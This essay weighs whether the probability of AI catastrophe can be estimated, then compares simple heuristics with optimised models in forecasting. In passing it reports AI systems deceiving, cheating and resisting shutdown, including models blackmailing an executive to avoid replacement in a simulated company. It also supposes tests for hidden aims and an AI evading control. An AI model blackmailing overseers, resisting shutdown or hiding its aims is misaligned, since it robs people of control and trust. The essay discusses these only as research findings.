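*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that a p(doom) figure is of little use between two well-informed rationalists, but is a good way to tell outsiders how worried someone is. The blogger Scott Alexander has repeatedly defended probabilities for one-off events, most directly in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

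The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A long, favourable review, *Book Review*, quotes many of the main passages, and none of them attaches a percentage to this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares instead distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. They say they cannot predict when superintelligence will arrive, but they regard its result as an "easy call". Soares had once insisted that people turn their uncertainty into a probability before they act, but in these passages he and Yudkowsky argue for action without giving one.

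Leaving out the number does not make the claim more cautious. "Will die" could mean a 90 percent chance or a 99.99 percent chance, and the reviewer, who largely agrees with the book, would insert "probably". The formula of Ord and colleagues also applies here, because doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. If the argument implies 99 percent but has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the probability would be 50 percent if it were flawed, the overall probability is about 94 percent. The difference hardly matters for the book's main recommendation, that nobody should build superintelligence under these conditions, because anyone who would refuse at 99 percent would also refuse at 94.

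## Arguments from evidence: can data fix the probability of something that has never happened?

Consistency rules out some sets of probabilities but never narrows them to one, so a particular figure for AI catastrophe has to come from evidence. The most obvious evidence is that no such catastrophe has happened yet. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much such a record should reassure us.

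### Laplace's rule and the turkey

Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the sunrise. Suppose that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day and that, before observing any days, a person considers every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s sunrises in n days, the probability of a sunrise tomorrow is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so it never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

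The same reasoning works for an event that has never occurred. If its yearly chance is p, the probability of n years without it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and averaging this over all values of p gives 1 ÷ (n + 1). Dividing the average for n + m years by the average for n years gives:

P(no event in the next m years) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

For an AI-caused catastrophe in the ten years from 2026, the result depends on when the counting starts.

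| Counting starts in | Years without a catastrophe (n) | Probability of no catastrophe in ten years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 70 | 71/81 | 12% |
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest | 14 | 15/25 | 40% |
| 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 4 | 5/15 | 67% |

All three rows use the same evidence, that AI has caused no catastrophe, and differ only in which years they treat as trials. A year counts as evidence only if AI could have caused a catastrophe in it, and the computers of 1956 could not. Someone who thinks that even today's systems are too weak should set n at zero, and the rule then gives a 91 percent chance of catastrophe in the first ten years in which AI could cause one. Hardly anyone believes that figure, which follows from Laplace's starting assumption that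 makes catastrophe in the first year as likely as not. Statisticians sometimes add half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the data, instead of Laplace's one of each, which alone lowers the 12 and 40 percent to about 6 and 23. The rule also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, although AI systems and their safeguards change every year.

The probability therefore depends mostly on the starting date and prior that people choose, rather than on the record. Forecasters have also used rules of this kind to predict when AI will reach a given capability, but there they can at least check the result. Laplace thought that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise tomorrow than his rule allows.

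Bertrand Russell used a chicken in 1912 to show how badly such reasoning can fail, and Gigerenzer uses a turkey. *Risk savvy*, a City AM article on Gigerenzer's book, describes a turkey that understands basic probability and gets corn from a farmer every day. Each delivery makes the turkey more confident, and after 100 days Laplace's rule gives it a 101 in 102 chance, or 99 percent, of getting corn tomorrow. But it is mid-December, and the farmer slaughters the turkey when it is most confident.

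The story illustrates why Volz and Gigerenzer confine Bayesian inference to small worlds. Fauriat (2026) argues more generally in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that whatever a model leaves out "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all". His other examples include the financial models in use before 2008, which left out the possibility of mortgages failing across many regions at once.

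Fauriat's description does not quite fit the turkey. The turkey's 1 percent probability for "no corn tomorrow" covers slaughter along with every other interruption, but the turkey has no idea that "no corn" might mean death, so it sees no reason to escape. The story does not favour heuristics either, because "expect tomorrow to be like today" is a very simple heuristic and would have served the turkey no better.

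A turkey that reasoned better would consider both the theory that the farmer keeps it as a pet and the theory that the farmer is fattening it for Christmas. Both predict corn every day until December, so 100 buckets of corn have a likelihood ratio of 1 and wouldn't change the probability the turkey gives to either theory. To find out which is true, it would need other evidence, such as what happened to last year's turkeys.

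### Three routes to a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory or by a record of good judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI. Induction fails because there is no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they think governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly because of a 10 percent risk of extinction, it should be able to explain how it arrived at that figure.

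Induction works well for insurers. The estimated risk of a car accident might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers the insurer uses, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but also a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, always takes some intuition. They think the problem is much worse for AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these indicates whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

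Even a large set of relevant cases may not help. The death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years follow a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks are rarer. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended this pattern to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the figure very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation extends seven more. The exponent that describes how quickly deadlier attacks become rarer also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, switching between those values changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

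Deduction needs a theory that people can rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds. He can because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only uncertainty is which bust. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as the brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. Even if their estimate is right, it doesn't show whether people would keep control of such a system. Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe have the form of a deduction, but he had to judge the probability of each step.

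Estimates of asteroid risk combine induction and deduction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often much larger ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy world agriculture. This too is an extrapolation beyond anything people have seen, but the same physical laws apply to asteroids of every size, and asteroids do not adapt to what people do.

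titotal points out that we can estimate how often an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth, but not whether people would manage to deflect it. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers describes a further difference between asteroids and AI. Scientists can calculate the natural risk from asteroids by ignoring what people do, and then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. This method doesn't work for AI, because without human action there would be no AI and no risk. Nor can they easily imagine AI development without safety work, because companies make their products controllable in order to sell them. An estimate of P(doom) therefore always includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger, and two people may give different figures because they expect different responses.

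The remaining option is the forecaster's own judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that calling a probability subjective lets forecasters avoid giving reasons that are still needed. They agree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that forecasters should allow for errors in their own analysis, as Ord and colleagues did for the Collider, but point out that this makes the result a guess. A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. Few people would believe someone who had predicted many elections correctly but then announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Scoring rules also barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate very small risks.

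Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that no estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, high or low, has a basis that a determined sceptic must accept. Their policy advice needs more support than that. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another reader asked how they could be so confident about this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answered partly that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. Many people would accept that political principle, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

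### Does a probability measure knowledge?

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. In a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to dispel the worry that a number claims too much knowledge. He describes three coins. The first is fair, and the second is probably biased, but nobody knows which way. The third may actually be something else, such as a roulette wheel or an election, with its results sorted arbitrarily into "heads" and "tails". Someone who has to give a probability of heads should say 50 percent each time, despite knowing a lot about the first coin and almost nothing about the third. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask.

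He is right about a single bet, but evidence affects the two coins' probabilities differently. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is still 50 percent for the fair coin. For the second coin, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at first, Laplace's rule raises it to 11/12, or about 92 percent. Two governments with the same P(doom) could differ in the same way. One might have good reason to fund more research before acting, while the other had little left to learn. In conversation it is easy to ask what a figure is based on, but headlines usually give the figure without an explanation.

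Alexander also argues that some numbers for one-off events are better than others. When Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a 17 percent chance that a president will be impeached, he expects several things to be true of the figure:

- It comes from a team whose forecasts are well calibrated.
- Other good forecasters and prediction markets arrive at similar figures.
- News changes the figure in a direction, and by an amount, that most people find sensible.
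- An oil trader who relies on such figures will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random.

Alexander asks readers to treat his 20 percent estimate that AI will destroy humanity by 2100 in the same way. But nobody can check the calibration of that figure, and well-informed forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. No one will make the same bet often enough to profit from it. People revise their estimates when news arrives, but they often disagree about whether to raise or lower them. So the success of Samotsvety's ordinary forecasts lends little support to probability estimates for extinction.

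His practical argument is stronger. Words such as "unlikely" cover both 5 and 25 percent, and people may want to act differently in the two cases. An anecdote from Narayanan and Kapoor illustrates this, although they use it against numerical estimates, concluding that people read the same number in wildly different ways. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. Experts were bewildered, and Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that 15 percent was about a thousand times too high for the label. Without the number, nobody would have noticed how differently Khan and the experts were using the word "optimist".

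Alexander's most vulnerable claim is that someone who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should put the probability at 50 percent. It relies on the principle of indifference, also associated with Laplace, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle is problematic because people can divide the possibilities in many ways.

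| Possibilities listed | Probability that AI destroys the world |
|---|---|
| It destroys the world; it does not | 50% |
| It destroys the world; it transforms the world without destroying it; it changes little | 33% |
| It destroys the world with a disease; with weapons; by some other means; it does not destroy the world | 75% |

The choice of date causes the same problem. A person who knows nothing about AI might give a 50 percent chance that it destroys the world by 2050 and, when asked separately, give the same chance for 2100. Together, these answers imply that AI has no chance of destroying the world between 2050 and 2100.

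Alexander soon stops relying on the 50 percent figure. He expects readers to find it too high, and replies that this is because they already know things, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world, which suggests a low prior. He adds that AI is probably more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so counting past technologies will not give the right figure. But the dispute is about how much more dangerous it is. His main point still holds, since a person can weigh what they know and name a number, although total ignorance does not give them a neutral starting point.

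People who feel ignorant about a question can give a badly wrong probability even without applying a formal principle. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure of anything, so he says 5 percent. Geologists' estimates come to about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer some 700 times too high. Some people may reach 5 percent for AI in the same way, but they have nothing like the geological record to check their answer against.

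### When rival theories predict the same history

A 2026 essay on LessWrong fully accepts Bayesian reasoning but concludes that evidence cannot settle P(doom), the probability of AI catastrophe. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific theories give about the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers keep collecting relevant data, which bring different initial estimates closer together. The essay argues that P(doom) is non-canonical because rival theories predict the same history up to now.

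It borrows two comparisons to illustrate this. In a parable by Yudkowsky, advanced AI is like an asteroid heading for the Earth. In a recent paper, Bostrom likens it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without AI. Someone who thinks in the first way may regard disaster as the default, while someone who thinks in the second may be more inclined to expect institutions to keep the danger under control. Both expect AI to improve next year without killing everyone, so such a year would hardly favour either theory.

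Suppose that each of the next five years brings evidence that is 1.05 times as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.28. A person who starts at 10 percent has prior odds of 1 to 9, which become 1.28 to 9, or about 12 percent. A person who starts at 90 percent has prior odds of 9 to 1, which become 11.5 to 1, or about 92 percent. After five years of seeing the same evidence, they are still 80 points apart. At this rate, the first person would need 45 years to reach 50 percent.

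The result therefore depends mostly on the priors, and the essay uses the theory of computation to examine where they come from. One standard method halves a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that can describe it. But the length depends on the programming language. If one language describes catastrophe with ten fewer bits than another, and all else is equal, the prior odds differ by a factor of 1,024. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 a year would take about 142 years to make up the difference. People's basic concepts play the role of the programming language. The disagreement is limited because a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, so the essay does not claim that any figure is as good as any other.

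Evidence can even increase disagreement. If a new AI system discovered thousands of unknown security flaws in software, one person might conclude that it could attack the world's computers, and another that engineers will use it to fix the flaws. If they interpret enough events in opposite ways, the gap between their estimates will grow and shrink, and may take a very long time to close.

One reader objected that aliens whose planet no meteor has ever struck could still use physics to work out their chances if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching at high speed. The essay's author agreed, because the aliens could learn how such an impact works from other observations of gravity and moving bodies. With AI, however, people disagree about the mechanism itself. The reader also suggested that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence and count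 the disasters. The author replied that unlimited computing power does not supply missing data. If several kinds of simulated world match everything observed so far, the reasoner still has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

This exchange shows that the real obstacle would be rival theories that fit the evidence equally well, not a lack of precedent. The essay's mathematics assumes that the theories fit equally well, but only observation can show whether they do. A theory is also easy to fit to events after they happen. An observation supports a theory only to the extent that the theory made it probable beforehand, so people who keep adjusting a theory to accommodate surprises should lose some confidence in it.

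Since 2025, researchers have observed AI systems deceiving people, cheating at tasks and resisting shutdown, often in experiments designed to elicit this behaviour. In one 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed models from several developers in a simulated company, and some of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. People who think that AI will acquire dangerous aims of its own can say that they expected this. Others can answer that the models were acting out a familiar kind of story in an artificial setting. Both explanations are possible, but the result may be more probable under one than under the other.

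Suppose a test catches 30 percent of systems with hidden aims and wrongly flags 10 percent of those without them. A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of hidden aims, so it would raise someone's probability that a system has them from 50 to 75 percent. A passed test has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, and would lower the same 50 percent only to 44 percent. Passing is weaker evidence than failing here because 70 percent of systems with hidden aims also pass.

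Much more would also have to happen for hidden aims in today's systems to lead to extinction. Suppose hidden aims are present in 90 percent of worlds heading for catastrophe and in 60 percent of safe ones. The chance of a failed test is then 28 percent in worlds heading for catastrophe and 22 percent in safe ones, a ratio of only about 1.3. With figures like these, observed behaviour is much more useful for choosing between theories of how AI systems work than between estimates of P(doom). The ratio need not stay near 1, but a few alarming or reassuring experiments should not bring people with estimates of 10 and 90 percent into agreement.

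The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on an observable step towards catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring computing resources worth $100 million. They must also agree on whether this event would raise or lower their estimates. This would prevent them from reinterpreting the result later and give them a forecast they could score.

The essay's second argument is about how the event is defined. If an existential catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can prove that one has occurred, because people might recover later. Any practical test must stop at some point and will misclassify some futures. This is a problem for definitions like Ord's, under which two people may be assigning probabilities to different events, but it does not affect a definition such as "humans are extinct by 2100".

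### Outcomes nobody has listed

Even people who agree on the mechanism may fail to imagine some of its results. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. When regulators assess a new drug, they already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, the list of harms is incomplete, and analysts tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst known disaster can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

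Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those known to God alone. They propose to keep moving possibilities from the last group into the second by writing detailed stories about them. One team writes a story, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause, and an agency publishes the results. The process then repeats with a new story.

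Their mathematical model shows what an analyst misses by skipping this exercise. Let λ be the expected number of times a year that an imagined catastrophe occurs, ξ the average loss when it does, and π the probability that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. On average, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A catastrophe with a 1 in 200 yearly rate and a loss of $100 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. If an analyst has a 20 percent chance of thinking of it, their estimate will leave out $400 million of that on average.

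The United States already does something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The request specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but insurers know which nearby buildings they cover and can work out much of the cost.

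The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it looks, however, because the underwriters estimate the losses from an attack, not how likely the attack is. The probability of an AI catastrophe is more disputed than the losses, and underwriters have no obvious expertise in estimating it. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but in their basic model these errors average out to zero. If the underwriters share a bias, repeating the exercise will not remove it. The stories also have to describe separate events, since including two versions of the same disaster would mean counting its losses twice.

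Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is a sensible precaution, since people may believe a story just because it is vivid. Carpenter and colleagues find that when the underwriters themselves are too anxious, one inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason. This finding is in tension with their claim that even biased speculation is better than none. The case for writing the stories is stronger if their main purpose is to find precautions. A story about an attack can show that a laboratory needs better security, even if nobody knows how likely the attack is.

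The method cannot estimate the probability of catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues leave these out of their estimate and warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident about those they have missed. They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because an AI system trying to escape human control might favour a plan that nobody had thought of. Anyone who wants a total P(doom) must still add a figure for the missing outcomes, and a list of imagined disasters cannot show how large it should be.

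## Prediction contests between simple rules and optimised models

Gigerenzer bases his case for simple rules on prediction contests as well as on the limits of Savage's axioms. Since the 1990s, he and others have compared simple rules with statistical models at predicting things like house prices, flu and customers' purchases. The simple rules have won often enough that their success needs explaining, because the models use more of the data.

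### Why ignoring data can help

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) uses London's daily temperatures in 2000 to show how a simpler model can predict better. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 days, then used each curve to predict other days. More flexible curves followed the 30 days more closely, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, gave the best predictions. The more flexible curves were overfitted, meaning that they also followed chance variations in the sample that did not recur on other days.

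A method's average squared error has three components:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across all possible samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. Noise is variation that no method can predict.

Suppose a bakery sells 50 loaves a day on average, with a variance of 25, so a typical day is about 5 loaves above or below the average. One baker ignores the sales records and always guesses that the average is 52. This guess has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4. Another baker uses the average sales over the last n days, which has no bias but a variance of 25/n. A third baker mixes the fixed guess with the average from the records.

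| Days of records | Error of the fixed guess | Error of the average | Error of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The fixed guess is more accurate than the average when there are six or fewer days of records. If the bakers wanted to predict sales on a particular day, noise would add 25 to every error in the table and leave the ranking unchanged.

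After five days, a mixture that gives the average a weight of w has an error of (1 − w)² × 4 + w² × 5. The error is lowest, at about 2.2, when w is 4/9, and equal weights do almost as well. So with five days of records, ignoring the data (an error of 4) is better than relying on them alone (an error of 5), but giving them about half the weight is better than either.

These results depend on the fixed guess being close. If the first baker had always guessed 56, the error would be 36, and the average would be more accurate from the first day. A third baker who still gave the average a weight of 4/9 would have an error of about 12 after five days, compared with 5 for the average alone.

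### The Bayesian reply

Bayes' rule gives the third baker's mixture if the baker starts out expecting the true figure to be within a few loaves of 52. A baker who was certain of 52 would have an infinitely strong prior and never learn from the sales records, while one with no expectations would use their average.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that some well-known heuristics have the same relation to Bayesian models. One of them is tallying, which counts the clues in favour of each option and ignores how much each clue matters. To predict a football match, a person might count which team has the better league position, won the last meeting, is playing at home and has scored more goals recently. Multiple regression would instead estimate a weight for each clue from past matches. A common way to stop regression from overfitting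 is to choose the weights that minimise:

sum of squared errors + θ × sum of squared weights

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ means a stronger prior expectation that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues assumed that people know in advance which way each clue points. They showed that, as θ grows without limit, all the weights shrink towards zero but become equal relative to one another, which gives the same predictions as tallying. A related model, with a prior that clues do not overlap, turns into take-the-best, the rule that relies on the first clue to distinguish two options.

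They tested these models on 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group had used to show the strength of heuristics. In that earlier contest, which Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, each method judged which of two things ranked higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Half the data sets came from a regression textbook, so the group had not just picked problems that suited heuristics. Regression fitted known cases best, with 77 percent correct, against 75 for take-the-best and 73 for tallying. On new cases regression did worst, with 68 percent correct, against 71 for take-the-best and 69 for tallying.

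When Parpart and colleagues varied the strength of the prior, a setting between the two extremes did best in all 20 data sets, whether the models had learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. The best setting could not have done worse than either extreme, because the scale includes both, but it could have been at one end and never was. Ordinary regression also did better than tallying once the researchers supplied the direction of each clue. Some of the heuristics' earlier advantage may therefore have come from regression getting the direction of a clue wrong when data were scarce. Take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression after 20 comparisons but worse after 100.

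Parpart and colleagues conclude that throwing information away is never the best solution. This holds for a Bayesian model with a suitable prior, but someone has to choose the prior. Parpart and colleagues tried a range of prior strengths and saw afterwards which worked best. People with plenty of past cases can do much the same by setting some aside for testing, but this is impossible without past cases.

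The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton write that all methods of learning from data "make bets" about the environment, and they report an artificial problem in which take-the-best had no bias but still lost to a version of the same rule that allows for overlap between clues. The difference was almost entirely due to variance.

Their account of a contest with neural networks also shows how much the result depends on the scoring. Nick Chater and colleagues found that take-the-best judged city populations less accurately than a neural network and other complex methods once the methods had learned from more than about 40 percent of the cities. But they had tested each method partly on cities it had already learned from, which rewards overfitting. When Henry Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size. The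 neural network was small and of a type dating from the 1980s, so the result is weak evidence about current machine learning.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Harry Markowitz, who shared the 1990 Nobel prize in economics, worked out how investors can best balance average return against risk. His method requires the expected return and variance of every asset, and the covariance of every pair, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With 50 assets, that means estimating 1,325 quantities. The 1/N rule puts an equal share of the money into each of N assets, as Markowitz did when he divided his retirement savings equally between shares and bonds. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) explain in *Heuristics* that because 1/N estimates nothing, it is likely to have a high bias but has no variance across data samples.

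DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of investment data. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, describe the procedure. Each model used ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the following month, and the researchers then moved the ten-year window forward by a month and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. They used three measures of success:

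- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility
- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in exchange for the risky one
- turnover, which is the amount of trading the strategy requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures, so an investor could not rely on the extra calculation to improve results. Overall, 1/N ranked first on certainty-equivalent return, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

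DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that the optimising models would need about 250 years of monthly returns to overtake 1/N with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. They used simulations based on the American stock market and assumed that returns follow the same pattern for centuries. Gigerenzer and Sturm infer that anyone with 50 assets and less than 500 years of data should prefer 1/N to Markowitz's method. That is fair for the method as DeMiguel and colleagues applied it, but an investor might be able to supply the method with better estimates.

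Defenders of optimisation addressed this point. If an asset's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 6 points, roughly as large as the return an investor hopes to earn. Markowitz's formula then finds the best portfolio for figures that are mostly chance. The defenders reported that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares (1/N) when the expected returns came from longer records, or even from rough but plausible assumptions. A similar defence in the trade magazine Benefits Canada was that 1/N leaves out essential knowledge about investing. Other researchers mixed 1/N with an optimised portfolio, and the mixture beat 1/N in most of their tests.

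Results that favour other strategies over 1/N need as much scrutiny as results that favour 1/N. The finance researcher Bowei Li warns that a few hand-picked data sets can make a strategy look better than it is, and proposes judging strategies by their combined performance on many. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that 1/N remains hard to beat.

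### Which customers will come back

Since the 1910s, mail-order companies have saved on postage by dropping customers who have not bought anything for a set period, typically nine months. This rule is called the hiatus heuristic. In 2008 the marketing researchers Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared it with the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates how often each customer buys and how likely they are to have left for good. The heuristic correctly classified 83 percent of a clothing retailer's customers as active or inactive, compared with 75 percent for the model. For an airline, the heuristic scored 77 percent and the model 74 percent, and for an online music shop both scored 77 percent. The model was better at forecasting the total number of purchases by all customers.

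Artinger, Kozodi and colleagues (2018), in *Recency*, extended the contest to 60 data sets and added two widely used statistical methods, logistic regression and random forests (which combine many decision trees). Only 24 of the data sets came from retail. In the others, the task was to predict, for example, whether a patient would return to hospital, a tornado would hit a city again or a team would win another championship. The methods learned from the first half of the period each data set covered and made predictions about the second half.

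The hiatus heuristic was the most accurate method on average, but it came first in only 60 percent of the data sets. It did badly at predicting the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest, where the order in which countries perform matters much more than how recently each last won.

Artinger and colleagues found no sign that the heuristic won because data were scarce. They think it won because the time since the last event was the most informative variable in 42 of the 60 data sets, which left the other variables little to add. This explanation works moderately well for the heuristic's lead over logistic regression, where their analysis accounts for 28 percent of the variation between data sets. It accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in the heuristic's lead over random forests, so they could not really say when a person should prefer the heuristic to a random forest.

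They also chose a form of logistic regression with no protection against overfitting, to see whether overfitting was a problem. A Bayesian would have used a version with a moderate prior, the kind of compromise that did best in Parpart and colleagues' tests. The contest therefore shows that the heuristic can beat some standard methods, but not that it beats the best use of the same data.

### Last week's flu

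Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were related to flu. Gigerenzer describes how Google's engineers analysed some 50 million search terms and built a model with 45 variables. The model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009 because it did not account for people searching for flu in summer. The engineers responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. David Lazer and colleagues later found that Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google closed the service in 2015.

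In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single number, last week's share of flu-related visits, as its prediction for this week. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* shows the results from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule was more accurate overall than Google Flu Trends, including its later versions. It also adjusted quickly to unexpected outbreaks, because each week's figure became the prediction for the next.

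The comparison was not quite even, because the rule started from the official figure for the previous week. Google had built Flu Trends to estimate flu before the official figures came out a week or two later. Lazer and colleagues had found that combining the search data with the delayed official figures gave better estimates than either source alone. Flu is also seasonal, so a forecaster who knows that cases usually rise in early winter can improve on a rule that always predicts no change.

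Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, agree that the simple rule did better and give reasons why disease is hard to forecast, including scarce data and the "prophet dilemma", in which people change their behaviour in response to a warning and so help to make it wrong. In their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest another simple rule, which assumes that the latest change will continue. If flu-related visits rise from 2 to 2.5 percent, the original rule predicts 2.5 percent for the next week and the new one predicts 3 percent. The new rule should do better while an outbreak is growing but will overshoot when the outbreak peaks.

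### Which banks will fail

Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. A simple measure, the leverage ratio, divides a bank's capital by its total assets. The more complicated risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight in that total, and large banks may use models with thousands of estimated quantities to decide how safe each asset is.

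Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of mortgages, and its models give mortgages a risk weight of 20 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are $20 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is a comfortable 20 percent. But its leverage ratio is 4 percent, and a 5 percent fall in the value of the mortgages would make it insolvent.

In 2014 David Aikman of the Bank of England, with Gigerenzer and others, tested how well capital ratios from before the 2008 financial crisis predicted which of more than 100 large banks failed in it. The leverage ratio distinguished failures from survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. The team also built a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a bank's finances, which did about as well as regression models that used more information.

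A hundred banks in one crisis provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases, because many of them failed for the same reason. If the next crisis begins with risky business loans instead of supposedly safe assets, risk weights might do better. The leverage ratio could also predict failures less well once regulators rely on it. It treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike, so a bank that has to meet only this requirement can take more risk without holding more capital. Katsikopoulos and colleagues' rule for predicting flu does not have this problem, because the flu cannot change its behaviour to exploit the rule.

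### Language models that reason for longer

A recent test applies the idea to AI systems. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) argues mathematically that someone who is unsure how reliable their evidence is can have good reason to stop after a few strong clues. Under certain conditions, this strategy gives exactly the same answers as take-the-best. This is another attempt to derive heuristics from a form of Bayesian reasoning, but here stopping early can be the best policy rather than just an approximation to it.

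Bogdan then asked seven language models questions with and without definite answers and varied how long they reasoned, collecting 7,875 responses. On questions chosen to involve Knightian uncertainty, longer reasoning reduced accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95 percent credible interval 8 to 26). It caused no such loss on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the middle-sized models, weaker in the two most advanced ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

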